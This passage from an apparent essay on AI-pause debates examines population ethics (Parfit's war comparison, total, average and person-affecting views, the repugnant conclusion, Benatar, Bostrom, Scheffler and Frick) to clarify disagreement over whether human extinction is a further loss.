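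The supporter could sincerely say, "I'm glad I care about humanity's future, because otherwise I'd have let it end, and that would be a disaster." This is decent evidence about how the supporter thinks of line 8, but weaker evidence that line 8 is objectively true or false, because an expressivist can say that we condemn racism even in imagined cases where we approve of it, and that this is why the joke isn't funny.

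Persistent disagreement doesn't settle the matter against moral realism either. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch (2009) examines several arguments from disagreement. He dismisses some and says the others are challenges that realists can probably meet, not refutations.

### Ways to criticize a value

Even Ayer allowed one kind of moral argument. If someone holds certain principles, we can argue that consistency requires them to react in a certain way to a new case. So the supporter and Victor have plenty to discuss, whichever theory of morality is true.

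They can check whether each person's judgements about different cases are consistent. They can also work out what a value implies and ask whether its holder accepts those implications. Torres (2022) does this to MacAskill's view that the universe is better the more happy people it contains. Torres argues that this view implies we should have more children now and eventually colonize as much of the universe as we can reach, which most people would find implausible or even repugnant. A supporter who relies on the view to defend line 8 can accept those implications or look for another reason to think that extinction would be a further loss.

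A debunking explanation is meant to undermine a judgement by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example from Peter Singer. Most people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill others, but they object less to diverting the trolley so that it kills one person. Singer suggests that we evolved a strong reaction to close-range violence, which our ancestors knew well, but had no time to evolve a reaction to trolleys. He concludes that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

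That last answer is itself a moral judgement, and Singer's evolutionary explanation would not undermine anything without it. The method can also be used against either side. Evolution might explain the supporter's horror at human extinction, since creatures that care about their offspring tend to leave more of them. It might also explain Victor's indifference, since our ancestors rarely had reason to think about strangers a thousand generations away. Neither explanation shows that the judgement is false, but each is a reason to ask what else supports it.

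The most general method is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed. A person starts with considered judgements, which are those made when calm, reasonably well informed and without a stake in the answer. The last condition is hard to meet on AI, since almost everyone alive stands to gain or lose. The person then looks for principles that would explain those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either. Philosophers call it biting the bullet when someone keeps an attractive principle and gives up the judgement. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant findings from other fields, including any debunking explanations.

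Singer complained that a method which can absorb every criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in reply, conceded most of the charge. But he thought the method does rule out declaring one class of judgements justified, or excluding another, before the process begins. So the supporter can't declare line 8 beyond question, and Victor can't dismiss every judgement about future people as sentiment.

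Two careful people may still reach different equilibria. Scanlon advises tracing where their reasoning diverged, whether in their starting judgements, the principles they considered or a later revision, and asking at each point who made the better decision. Sometimes this will change one person's mind, but it may only help them understand the disagreement better.

### The nuclear waste example

Most people think we should store nuclear waste safely, although some of it will stay dangerous for longer than any country has existed. In a 2022 interview with Michigan Public, MacAskill cited burying this waste as a case where we already plan to protect people tens of thousands of years ahead. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) names nuclear waste burial and climate change as two exceptions to our usual neglect of the distant future.

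Victor supports safe storage. The supporter accuses him of inconsistency: "You give no weight to future people when we talk about extinction, but you'd spend billions to protect them from a leak."

Victor replies that he never said future people don't matter, only that nothing is lost when people fail to come into existence. Somebody who lives two centuries from now can suffer from radiation, but somebody who never lives can't suffer or miss anything. This is a person-affecting answer, which counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* retells a case from Derek Parfit that supports the first half of the reply. A man leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. He has harmed that child, even though the child didn't exist when he left the glass.

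The supporter's version of the accusation fails, but there is a better one. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* compares two catastrophes. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so his laziness was worse for them. In the second, a community chooses an energy policy that raises the standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe.

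A policy on that scale changes who is born. People marry different partners or have children at different times, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. Parfit notes that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed whichever policy was chosen. The victims of the second catastrophe would therefore not have existed without the policy that caused it. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for them or for anyone else.

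This is awkward for Victor if he holds the narrow person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. That view includes the technician's victims but not the policy's. A national programme for storing waste resembles the policy more than it resembles one unchecked tank, since it affects where people work and what they pay for electricity over several generations. Victor wants the waste to stay sealed for ten thousand years, but his view gives him no reason to care about most of that period.

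Victor could accept this implication and support only as much safety as is needed by people alive today and later people who will exist in any case. Or he could adopt a principle that Parfit formulates: if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is bad when a different group of people could have existed instead and had better lives. Under this principle, the leak is bad even if it is not worse for any particular person. The principle doesn't apply to extinction, where the numbers differ enormously, so Victor could accept it and still reject line 8.

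Another of Parfit's examples would help Victor find out whether he believes this principle. Two medical programmes would each result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with the same handicap, but there is money for only one. The first treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born healthy. The second advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit was inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile. If Victor agrees, he already rejects the narrow view, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

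The new position may not be stable. Parfit expected that some wider principle would cover cases where the number of people who would exist differs, though he wasn't sure what it would be. Decades later, in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017), he favoured wide person-affecting principles, which count being brought into existence as a benefit. If Victor accepted those, he would find it much harder to say that nothing is lost when billions of good lives never begin.

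The test shows that Victor can't keep both the narrow view and his reason for sealing the waste for ten thousand years, so he has to revise one of them. It doesn't show which one, or that humanity's absence would be a loss. Parfit acknowledged a limit to his own argument in the earlier essay, where he wrote that "we do not yet have an adequate reply" to people who see nothing bad in our descendants being worse off than the different people who could have existed instead.

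### Mistaking a factual objection for a value

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a factual objection as a difference in values. Suppose Fiona says that a pause in one country would only move the research to another. The supporter answers, "We just have different values. I care about my grandchildren's future." Fiona cares about it too, but she has denied line 9, that slowing development would make extinction less likely, and the supporter has not defended it. If she is right, even someone who cared about future generations above everything else would have no reason to want the pause.

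Many disputes that appear to be about values are really about facts, usually the effects of an action, so it makes sense to check those first. Ayer overstated this point when he claimed that all such disputes are really about facts or logic. Victor is a counterexample, because he accepts the supporter's facts and still disagrees. Ayer also described people as disparaging an opponent's moral sense once the factual arguments have run out, but the supporter did so before the factual arguments had started.

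The mistake is more tempting with Victor, because he does have different values. Suppose he says the supporter has badly underestimated how many people would die waiting for new medicines. That is an objection to line 10, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on what Victor thinks about the year 3000. The supporter may suspect that Victor likes high estimates because they suit his conclusion. Even if he does, the supporter would have to check the figures to find out whether the estimate is too high.

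## How views about future people change the size of the loss

Line 8 of the argument for slowing AI is that humanity's absence would be a far larger loss than eight billion deaths. The supporter accepts this and Victor rejects it, but neither has said how large the loss would be or how to measure it. Both answers depend on whether and how one counts people who don't exist yet.

### Parfit's comparison

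Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is worse than the one before it. The question is which gap is bigger, the first (between peace and the war with survivors) or the second (between that war and extinction). Parfit thought the second gap was very much greater, but he believed that most people would choose the first. Researchers have since tested that belief with surveys.

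His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the part so far would last a fraction of a second. Only the 100% war would rule out the rest of that history, because the survivors of the 99% war could continue it.

He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others would mourn the lost achievements in science, art and justice, and their reason doesn't depend on counting lives.

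### Five views and one invented case

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that a trillion more will live if humanity survives, and that each life is worth 1 unit of well-being. Anyone killed in a war loses the whole unit. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million survivors, whose descendants still number a trillion.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. This equals *n* × *a*, where *n* is the number of people who ever live and *a* is their average well-being. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives formulas for this and several rival theories. Peace is worth 1,008 billion units, the 99% war 1,000.08 billion, and extinction nothing. The gap between peace and the war is 7.92 billion units, and the gap between the war and extinction is 1,000.08 billion, about 126 times as large.

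The narrow person-affecting view leaves out anyone whose existence depends on what we choose, so it does not count the trillion later people. The first gap is still 7.92 billion units, but the second shrinks to 0.08 billion units, one for each of the 80 million additional people the larger war kills. The first gap is now 99 times the second.

On the average view, the value of an outcome is its average, *a*. Peace has an average of 1. The 99% war lowers it by less than 0.01, because the trillion good lives far outnumber the ruined ones. Extinction leaves only the 8 billion victims, whose lives each have a value of 0, so the average falls to 0. The drop from the 99% war to extinction is again about 126 times the drop from peace to the 99% war. But if the last generation lived full lives and had no children, the average would stay at 1, so there would be no loss on this view.

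Critical-level views are variants of the total view on which an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some threshold *c*. The value of an outcome is *n* × (*a* − *c*). If *c* is 0.2, each of the trillion later lives adds 0.8 units, and the second gap is about 101 times the first.

The last view is the procreation asymmetry, which Mogensen defines in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. On this view, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. A simple formula would add up the well-being of the people who exist in any case and subtract the misery of any extra people whose lives are not worth living. Nobody in the invented case has such a life, so the figures match those of the narrow person-affecting view.

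| View | First gap | Second gap | Loss from killing everyone | Loss if the last generation dies content and childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.92 | 1,000.08 | 1,008 | 1,000 |
| Critical-level (*c* = 0.2) | 7.92 | 800.08 | 808 | 800 |
| Average | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow person-affecting | 7.92 | 0.08 | 8 | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 7.92 | 0.08 | 8 | 0 |

The figures are in billions of units, except in the average row, which is in units per life and can't be compared with the others. The last column shows the further loss, excluding the killing.

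Some of the assumptions behind the table hardly matter. If the dead had already enjoyed half their lives, the total view's ratio would rise from 126 to about 253 and the narrow view's would stay at 99. The size of the future matters more. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. The total view's second gap would then be about 63,000 times the first. Rendall cites an estimate that the 100% war would be roughly a million times worse than the 99% war. None of these estimates changes the narrow view's ratio.

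The assumption that the survivors recover is the one most likely to mislead. If the 80 million could never rebuild and died out within a few generations, the 99% war would by itself eliminate nearly the whole trillion, and the first gap would be larger even on the total view. The two gaps are equal when the survivors have roughly an even chance of recovery. So someone who says the first gap is bigger may care as much about future generations as Parfit did, but doubt that the survivors could rebuild civilization.

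### The repugnant conclusion

The total view implies that for any population, however good its lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with excellent lives, worth 1 unit each, have a total of 10 billion units. If 11 trillion people have lives barely worth living, at 0.001 units each, their total is 11 billion, so on the total view theirs is the better world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) reports that Parfit described what is left in such lives as "muzak and potatoes".

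Defenders of the total view can reply that the conclusion is very hard to escape. They start with ten people at level 10 and add ten more at level 6, without affecting the first ten. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers have good lives. Next, they replace this world with one in which all twenty people are at 8.5. That seems better, because the average has risen from 8 to 8.5 and everyone is equal. So twenty people at 8.5 are better than ten at 10, or at least not worse. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

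Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, observe that it is a problem for any moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

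These replies show that other views share the total view's problem, which is a modest defence. A stronger defence is that line 8 doesn't depend on the total view. The people in the invented case have lives as good as ours, and someone can regret the loss of a trillion such lives while denying that any number of lives barely worth living could make up for it. Parfit found the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and still thought the second gap far greater than the first. If Victor uses the repugnant conclusion to persuade the supporter to give up the total view, he will have weakened only one of several arguments for line 8.

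### Trouble for averages and thresholds

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, since a world of barely tolerable lives has a low average however many people it contains. But it has stranger consequences. Suppose ten people live at level 100. Adding one tormented person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people with decent lives at 50 lowers it to 75. The average view therefore implies that we should prefer to add the tormented person, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even less appealing example, in which the average view ranks a world of millions of people under torture above a world of one person tortured very slightly more.

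The average view also makes the badness of extinction depend on people who died long ago, whom the table leaves out. If we add 100 billion past lives, each worth 1 unit, and change nothing about the present or the future, the second gap falls from 126 times the first to about nine times. As we add more past lives, the ratio keeps falling, until the first gap is nearly 99 times the second, as on the narrow view.

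Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when there is a large enough "background population" that our choices can't affect, many theories that don't simply add up the value of lives start to agree with some theory that does. The average view is one example. In a very large population, an extra person raises the average if their life is better than the existing average and lowers it if their life is worse, so the existing average works as a critical level. If most lives in history were wretched, good future lives would raise the average and their absence would be a great loss.

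The choice of critical level therefore matters, and defenders of critical-level views have to make it openly. In the invented case, a critical level of 0.2 leaves most of the further loss, while a level of 1 removes all of it. At a level of 1.2, each future life counts as making the world slightly worse, so the absence of a trillion people is a gain of 200 billion units, far more than the 8 billion that the dead lose. Someone who held that view would think it better for humanity to end, even though they expected future people to live exactly as well as we do.

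Greaves describes the dilemma this creates. If the threshold is low, a vast population just above it counts as better than any smaller population of excellent lives, which is almost the repugnant conclusion. If the threshold is high, the view implies that it is bad to create some people who would be glad to be alive, and it can rank adding many such people below adding a few tormented ones. A defender might choose a middle threshold and say that a life just above it is fairly good, so a vast number of such lives really could be better than a few excellent ones. That reply helps with the first objection but makes the second one worse.

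Variable value views are a compromise between the total view and the average view. One version values a population at *a* × *g*(*n*), where *a* is average wellbeing, *n* is the number of people, and *g* rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Each extra person therefore adds less value as the population grows, so on these views Noah had a stronger duty to have children after the Flood than we have now. The badness of extinction depends on where *g* flattens. If it flattens at around 10 billion lives, most of a trillion future lives would add almost nothing. Variable value views avoid the repugnant conclusion, but this version still implies the sadistic conclusion.

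### Narveson and neutrality about new lives

The philosopher Jan Narveson is a well-known defender of Victor's position. He wrote, in a sentence Greaves quotes, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a couple who decide against having a child make nobody worse off, however happy the child would have been. Narveson saw nothing bad in every couple on Earth making the same decision, even though humanity would die out. He concluded that we have no moral obligation to keep the species going.

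The strongest objection to a narrow person-affecting view comes from the non-identity problem, which Victor has already faced in the case of nuclear waste. The problem is just as awkward for him in the case of AI, because a pause would also change who is born. Suppose that developing AI quickly would give everyone now alive a slightly better life, but the trillion people who come later would have 0.3 units each. A slower policy would produce a different trillion people with 1 unit each, so developing AI quickly makes no future person worse off. On the narrow view, the shortfall of 700 billion units therefore doesn't matter, and the slight gain to people now alive is enough to justify developing AI quickly.

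Parfit thought that lowering the quality of future lives is just as bad when it is worse for nobody as when it is worse for someone, and called this the No-Difference View. In a later talk, he said he had once hoped everyone would accept it, but admitted that not everyone had. In *Reasons and Persons*, he had suggested concealing the non-identity problem, if possible, from people deciding whether to expand nuclear energy. He thought they would be more likely to choose well if they still falsely believed that a risky policy would be against the interests of its future victims.

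Victor's best reply is the principle he considered earlier, that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off. He can use it to condemn the 0.3-unit future without implying that extinction is a further loss. He could also loosen his person-affecting view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, looser versions tend to bring back the repugnant conclusion.

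There is a second objection, which concerns what "neutral" means. Mogensen sets out an argument by the philosopher John Broome, using a woman called Afryea and a man, Beom-seok, who may or may not ever exist. If neutral meant "exactly as good", then a world with Afryea alone at level 5 would be exactly as good as one where both are at 5, and exactly as good as one where she is at 5 and he is at 6. The last two worlds would then be equally good, which is absurd, because Beom-seok is better off in one of them and Afryea is no worse off. So neutral has to mean something looser, namely that the world with the extra person is neither better than, nor worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without him. Now compare these outcomes:

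| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both, and in C they have more well-being in total and share it equally. B is not worse than A, because B only adds a life worth living. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Afryea is worse off, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is supposed to be neutral. The supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out the loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy and takes it as a reason to reject the idea that new lives are neutral. Other philosophers have kept the idea and accepted that this neutrality is greedy.

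Greedy neutrality can cancel good things too. In Mogensen's variation, an outcome with Afryea at 6 and Beom-seok at 1 is no better than one with Afryea alone at 5, even though Afryea is better off. Mogensen warns that anyone who treats new lives as neutral may therefore struggle to say that humanity's survival is better than its extinction, whatever other good things survival would bring.

For Victor, the trillion neutral lives that survival adds could also cancel the benefit to the 8 billion people now alive, who keep their lives. That benefit is his reason for saying that survival is better than a massacre. In a third possible outcome, everyone alive sacrifices so much for their descendants that their own lives are worth 0, while the trillion get 1.1 units each. This outcome is better than ordinary survival because it contains the same people and more well-being (1,100 billion units against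 1,008 billion). But it is not better than the massacre, because compared with the massacre it only adds new lives. Survival is worse than the sacrifice, so it can't be better than the massacre either.

The narrow view seems to avoid this by leaving the trillion out whenever the choice determines whether they exist. Survival is then better than the massacre by 8 billion units, as in the table. But if we compare the outcomes two at a time, the sacrifice is better than survival, survival is better than the massacre, and the sacrifice is no better than the massacre. Victor can accept this if he thinks that what is better depends on which options are available, but most people expect that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

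### When good lives don't count and bad ones do

The asymmetry appeals to many people because it matches how they think about having children. They think a couple has no duty to have a child who would be happy, but has a strong reason not to have a child whose life would contain only agony.

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. Suppose 1% of the trillion future people would have miserable lives, worth −1 each. On the total view, the other 990 billion lives outweigh the miserable ones. On the asymmetry, those 990 billion lives add nothing, while the miserable lives count as 10 billion units of harm. Killing everyone would deprive the people now alive of 8 billion units of value and prevent 10 billion units of harm, so it would be the better outcome on the simple formula.

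Mogensen replies that the simple formula assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and that Broome's argument gives believers in the asymmetry an independent reason to reject this assumption. Suppose Afryea has a welfare level of 5 in each of three worlds. In the first she is alone, in the second two other people live at 1 each, and in the third the same two live at −1 and 5. The third is plausibly better than the second, because one person's gain exceeds the other's loss. The second is not worse than the first, so neither is the third, even though it includes a miserable life. A future that mixes many good lives with a few bad ones therefore need not be worse than no future at all.

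This answer stops the asymmetry from recommending extinction, but it requires accepting greedy neutrality and the problems that brings. Every view in the table has problems of this kind. Greaves surveys impossibility theorems showing that no theory can satisfy various lists of principles that each seem compelling, and concludes that choosing a theory means choosing which intuition you are least unwilling to give up. A person who can't choose may still have reason to lean one way, since Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that one approach to such uncertainty increasingly favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows. An ugly implication of Victor's view therefore counts against it, but the supporter needs to compare it with the ugly implications of their own view.

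### Astronomical waste

A trillion future people is a small number by the standards of this literature. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live if a technologically mature civilization settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumed about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each surrounded by a computer capable of 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, those computers could run 10<sup>38</sup> human lives every century, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also estimated the loss for biological humans. At 10 billion people per star, it is more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

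Bostrom argued that utilitarians who accept the total view should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though these figures seem to favor speed, and so racing ahead with AI. By "existential risk" he meant the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If the settled galaxies would support life for a billion years, a 1% chance of never settling them would lose as much life, on average, as arriving 10 million years late. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

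For someone who accepts all of this, the benefits lost during a ten-year pause in AI development are trivial compared with even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They could still oppose the pause because they thought it wouldn't reduce the risk, or would increase it, but hardly because it would delay the benefits.

Bostrom then asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do, and his answer comes close to Victor's. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, extinction takes an average of perhaps 40 years from each person (about six billion people when he wrote). That makes it a very important concern, in the same broad range as world poverty and disease, but not one that overrides everything else. If instead there is at least a 1% chance that technology will let some people now alive survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better future, those people have a great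 deal to lose both from extinction and from a delay that lets them die of old age first. The person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the two dangers, and Bostrom thought this should lead her to put more emphasis on speed.

Bostrom's standard utilitarian and Victor could therefore agree about the chance of catastrophe, the number of stars and the prospects for medicine, and still want different policies. Learning more astronomy would not settle their disagreement. Bostrom pointed out that the argument also reaches beyond utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty more than pleasure will reach much the same conclusion, as long as they think a good life is worth no less because many others exist or because it comes later. They must also think it is a loss when a good life is never lived, which Victor denies.

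### Torres's three positions

Torres's classification is useful because it doesn't require a theory of population ethics. It starts from what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The three positions differ in what they add to this view.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so the absence of future people adds nothing to the loss. Narveson and Victor hold this view, as does Torres, with some qualifications. Torres thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Some equivalence theorists don't think in terms of better and worse outcomes at all. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people who never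 exist cannot reject anything.

On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also bad because of what would be missing. The total view is the obvious example, but a person can hold a further-loss view without accepting the total view.

On pro-extinctionist views, the state of being extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence. The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known modern defender of such a view, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. For people who exist, pain is bad and pleasure is good. But he claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it. So, he reasons, a person who never exists avoids all the pain of life and is deprived of nothing. He concludes that we should stop having children.

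Mogensen tests the inference on a man whose life begins with a blissful first half, worth 5, followed by mild suffering, worth −1. On Benatar's account, the suffering counts against this life when compared with never existing, and the bliss doesn't count in its favor. Benatar concludes that the man would have been better off never existing. Mogensen sees the same flaw here as in the argument from the asymmetry to extinction, which is that even if the bliss is neutral in this comparison, it doesn't follow that the bliss and the suffering together are bad.

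Torres pictures the three positions on a graph of the badness of the outcome against the number of people killed. All three lines climb together until the last person dies, when the equivalence theorist's line levels off, the further-loss theorist's jumps, and the pro-extinctionist's drops. On the total view, using the table's figures, the line climbs to 8 billion units as people die and then jumps by another 1,000 billion.

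An AI system that killed everyone would horrify Benatar, Victor and the supporter alike, and their agreement matters for disputes about AI. Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, and accepts only dying out. He even allows that the last generation might suffer so much that having a few more children to slow the decline would be justified.

There are exceptions, including at least one fringe environmental group that has called for killing everybody. Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, face an objection that the philosopher R. N. Smart raised in 1958. He imagined a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. Everyone it killed would have suffered at least a little if they had lived, so a negative utilitarian should apparently approve of using it. As Mogensen notes, this overlooks the animals left behind, whose suffering might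 increase or decrease without us. People who agree with the ancient philosopher Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies would also see little harm in a massacre that nobody felt or saw coming. These positions are all rare, and Victor holds none of them.

### What to ask

Asking people whether extinction would be bad won't place them on this map, because Benatar, Victor and the supporter would all say yes if they pictured a massacre. These questions do better:

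1. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died content, would that be a loss, an improvement or neither?
2. Which of Parfit's two gaps is larger, assuming that the survivors of the 99% war would fully recover?
3. If a thousand times as many people could live in the future, would extinction be a thousand times worse?
4. Would it be a loss if future people whose lives were only just worth living never existed? What about people with lives like yours?
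5. Do happy future lives count in favour of humanity's survival, and do miserable ones count against it?
6. What do you expect most future lives to be like?

The first question separates Torres's positions. The second checks the first and has to include the assumption about recovery. Someone who answers yes to the third is probably adding up lives, as on the total view. Someone who thinks extinction would be a great loss but answers no to the third either gives less weight to each extra life or cares about something other than the number of lives. The fourth question tests for a critical level, and the fifth tests for the asymmetry.

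The sixth question is about a person's forecast, because a forecast can lead us to misjudge his values. Suppose a man tells the supporter that the world would be better off without us. He might accept Benatar's argument, in which case how pleasant the future turns out to be makes no difference to him. Or he might have concluded from the figures for war, hunger and child abuse that most lives will go on being bad. To check for this, the supporter could ask him to imagine that poverty will keep falling and that nearly everyone born after 2100 will have a good life. If he then says that it would be a pity for humanity to end, he and the supporter may have the same values but disagree about how people will live in the future.

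## Reasons for humanity to continue that do not count future lives

Suppose a woman tells the supporter that extinction would be a terrible loss, but no worse if a thousand times as many people could have lived. Her answer contradicts the total view, but she may not be judging the loss by adding up lives. She may want people to keep reading, farming and arguing after she dies, or want the species itself to last, and neither wish becomes a thousand times stronger because more people might live in the future.

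Reasons like hers could appeal to Victor, who thinks that nobody loses anything by never being born. He could keep that view and still want humanity to continue.

### A world with no successors

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. (By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.) He thinks most of us would feel profound dismay, even though we wouldn't be there to see it, and that much of what we do would seem less worth doing. For example, a cancer researcher carries on cheerfully knowing that a cure may come only after her death, but she might well stop if she knew the asteroid was coming.

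Some of that dismay is grief for particular people, because the asteroid kills everyone we love who outlives us. To remove this grief, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, and the last generation grows old. James imagined people sinking into apathy, losing interest even in sex, and lavishing attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and stop caring much how they went. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

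Scheffler conjectures that people in an infertile world would find their situation catastrophic. Everyone now alive will also die before very long, yet we don't treat that as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born. If the conjecture is right, Scheffler concludes, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us in some respects than our own survival, and we are less selfish than we suppose.

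Scheffler doubts that these people are upset because they grew up expecting humanity to go on, whereas we have always known that we will die. People raised as the last generation, he suggests, might never have acquired any confidence in what they did. He grants that part of the distress is dread of a helpless old age with nobody to run the hospitals. But he asks us to imagine robots that would look after the last people well, and he finds it incredible that this would make everyone calm about the end.

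This is a forecast of how people would behave, and nobody can test it directly. Scheffler admits that neither his speculations nor the novelist's have special authority, and he claims to describe only people who share his attitudes. Victor may not share them, and he might go on enjoying playing the cello in the infertile world as much as ever. Scheffler thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as before, and that friendship would still matter a good deal. The cancer researcher could turn to easing the last patients' pain and find that work just as meaningful, in which case losing the future need not make her life worse overall.

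Scheffler uses another thought experiment to separate the prediction that people would despair from a claim about value. An all-powerful being offers the people of the infertile world either real successors or a drug that would make them falsely believe in successors. Either would restore their enthusiasm. If they would still much rather have the real successors, they think the worth of what they do depends on whether anyone will actually follow them. They might be mistaken. Scheffler thinks they are probably right about cancer research, whose value lies mostly in the people it will help, but he is unsure about history and philosophy.

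Victor's view already counts the despair, because the people suffering it exist. How much despair there would be is an empirical question. But if he would choose real successors over the drug, he wants something that his view leaves out. He could not have discovered this from another estimate of how many trillions of people might live.

Mark Johnston, reviewing Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, worried that its lectures make life resemble a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's projects get their value from the next generation, the last generation's projects have no value, so neither do those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours. Scheffler observes that in practice the distant end of humanity doesn't trouble people. He recalls the nine-year-old in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. He thinks we need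 humanity to last a healthy and indefinitely long time after us. He isn't sure that we have a reason for drawing the line there, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years.

That explains why we are calm, but it doesn't show that we should be. A better answer to Johnston is that a generation's projects need not get all their value from the next generation's projects. A treatment that spares ten generations from cancer was worth finding even if the eleventh is the last, because being spared cancer is good for people whether or not anyone follows them.

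### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Scheffler also remarks that valuing something normally means seeing reasons to preserve it. The socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism along these lines, arguing that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. Someone who would trade a painting for any slightly better one values the amount of beauty on the wall rather than that particular painting. Mogensen cites Cohen among those who think it is appropriate to value humanity itself in this way.

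Cohen's reason applies to what already exists, so it isn't a reason to create more people, and it would not have counted against humans never evolving. It also has no force for someone who denies that humanity is valuable. For example, someone who thinks mainly of wars and factory farms could accept everything Cohen says about paintings and still see nothing in humanity worth conserving.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two explanations of why we should ensure that humanity lasts. One is that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just as a means, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. He likens humanity in this respect to the wonders of nature.

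Someone who values the tiger species for its own sake wants tigers to continue to exist, but she needn't want a healthy, stable population of ten thousand to grow, even if the forests could hold more. Valuing humanity in the same way gives us a reason to prevent its extinction, but not to have large families or settle other galaxies. It also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because it doesn't trade the quality of lives against their number.

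This lets someone be neutral about new lives, as Narveson was, and still accept that humanity's absence would be a further loss. Broome's objection threatens this combination because greedily neutral lives might cancel the value of humanity's survival. Frick takes up this objection in the same article. One way to resist it is to talk about reasons for action instead of ranking whole futures. On this approach, the value of humanity gives us a reason to sustain it, and that reason isn't weakened by the fact that the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them. Victor could decide what to do on that basis, but he would still need to explain which future is better.

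Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to every view on which humanity's survival is good partly for some reason besides the welfare of future lives. He argues that any such additional value will at some point conflict with that welfare, and that these views can't resolve the conflict plausibly. For example, we might have to choose between a million years in which people are barely content and half a million in which they flourish. If lasting longer always takes priority, we should accept many drab lives, or worse ones, to keep the species going. If welfare always takes priority, it is hard to see what the additional value contributes.

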